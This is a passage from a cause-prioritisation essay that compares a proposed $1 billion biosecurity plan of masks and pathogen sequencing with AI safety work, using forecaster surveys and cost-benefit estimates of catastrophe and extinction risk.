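The assumption that the plan would halve the risk is as much a judgement as the 2%. The written plan is presented as a hypothesis and gives no figure for how far it would lower the risk. It assumes that people would wear the masks properly and have clean places to take them off. It expresses less confidence that masks would be enough against mirror bacteria, where the danger comes from the surroundings as well as from other people, and it describes home-made clean rooms as speculative. If the plan had a 50% chance of halving the risk and otherwise did nothing, it would remove half a percentage point on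 average instead of one. RAND researchers have worked out what physical defences the American population would need until drugs arrived. Their work helps to show whether the approach is practical, but not how much it would reduce the risk.

Snyder-Beattie also had a conflict of interest, since he supplied the risk estimate, led the team behind the plan and was recruiting people to carry it out. Advocates of AI safety projects have the same incentive to be optimistic, and nobody has shown that any of those projects would cut the AI risk by a tenth.

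### If AI drives the biological risk

Another reply is that AI may be what makes pathogens so dangerous, in which case working on AI reduces both risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting about risks where the two fields converge. Snyder-Beattie agrees that they are connected, and worries that openly available models could let a few dozen people do what once took a Soviet-sized programme.

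The connection between AI and pandemic risk supports work on both. Safeguards on AI models would prevent some pandemics, but masks and clean air would protect people from a pathogen whether a terrorist, a laboratory accident or an AI system released it. He adds that good defences could make biological weapons less attractive to an AI system. If pathogens accounted for a tenth of a 10% AI risk, halving that part would remove another half a percentage point. The gain would probably be smaller, since a capable system could look for another method.

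The link weakens the claim that biology is neglected, though it isn't a reason to ignore biology. Some people who work on AI safeguards are already reducing the biological risk but aren't counted among the 100.

### How XPT participants would divide the money

In surveys before and after the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked participants to divide an additional $10,000 among the risks, and then the time of 100 new researchers. Participants also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks.

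According to Hadshar, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except that superforecasters in the later survey gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI. Hadshar's explanation is that they thought AI deserved less total funding than nuclear risk, but that AI's current funding fell further short of what it deserved.

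These answers support Snyder-Beattie's distinction but not his conclusion. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but still gave AI more of the extra money, so they weren't just ranking the risks by size. They did not favour pathogens, although they could have done so for the same reason.

The result is a weak objection to the plan, though. Participants were dividing money between broad fields, three years before Snyder-Beattie published a specific proposal with a price. They were also judging which fields were short of money in 2022. Someone who thought the average biosecurity project was worse than the average AI project could still think 30 million masks were good value.

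### Whether the plan is worth its price

A government can decide whether $1 billion of masks and sequencing is good value without ranking the two hazards. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even if future generations are given no weight. They combine Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics with a 5% chance of nuclear war, and estimate at least a 17% chance that one of the three kills 5 billion people over a century. For an American, that means about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

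Their figure for AI is too high if Ord's 10% includes many futures in which an AI system takes control and leaves people alive. But they note that the argument often needs only a risk above some low value, and a post called *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* applies their method to the superforecasters' much lower forecasts. Its author multiplied the expected American deaths by $7 million each and discounted the result at 3% a year. These are the values to the United States of cutting each risk by 1% of its size:

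| Event by 2100 | Natural and engineered pathogens | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | $5.0 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Extinction | $0.3 billion | $10.5 billion |

On these figures, a $1 billion plan would pay for itself if it reduced the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 0.2%. Masks last 10 to 20 years and the sequencing could cost $100 million a year, so protection until 2100 might cost about ten times as much. That would raise the required reduction to 2%, still far less than half. The author hadn't checked the workings, but the results match a calculation that assumes every death happens in 2100. With a 3% discount rate, that assumption makes the results too low.

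The plan therefore seems worth funding even for someone who accepts the superforecasters' figures and doubts that it would achieve most of what Snyder-Beattie hopes. Whether it should come before work on AI depends on whether the aim is to prevent catastrophe or extinction. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by a given proportion is worth nearly as much for pathogens as for AI, but the same proportional reduction in extinction risk is worth 35 times as much for AI.
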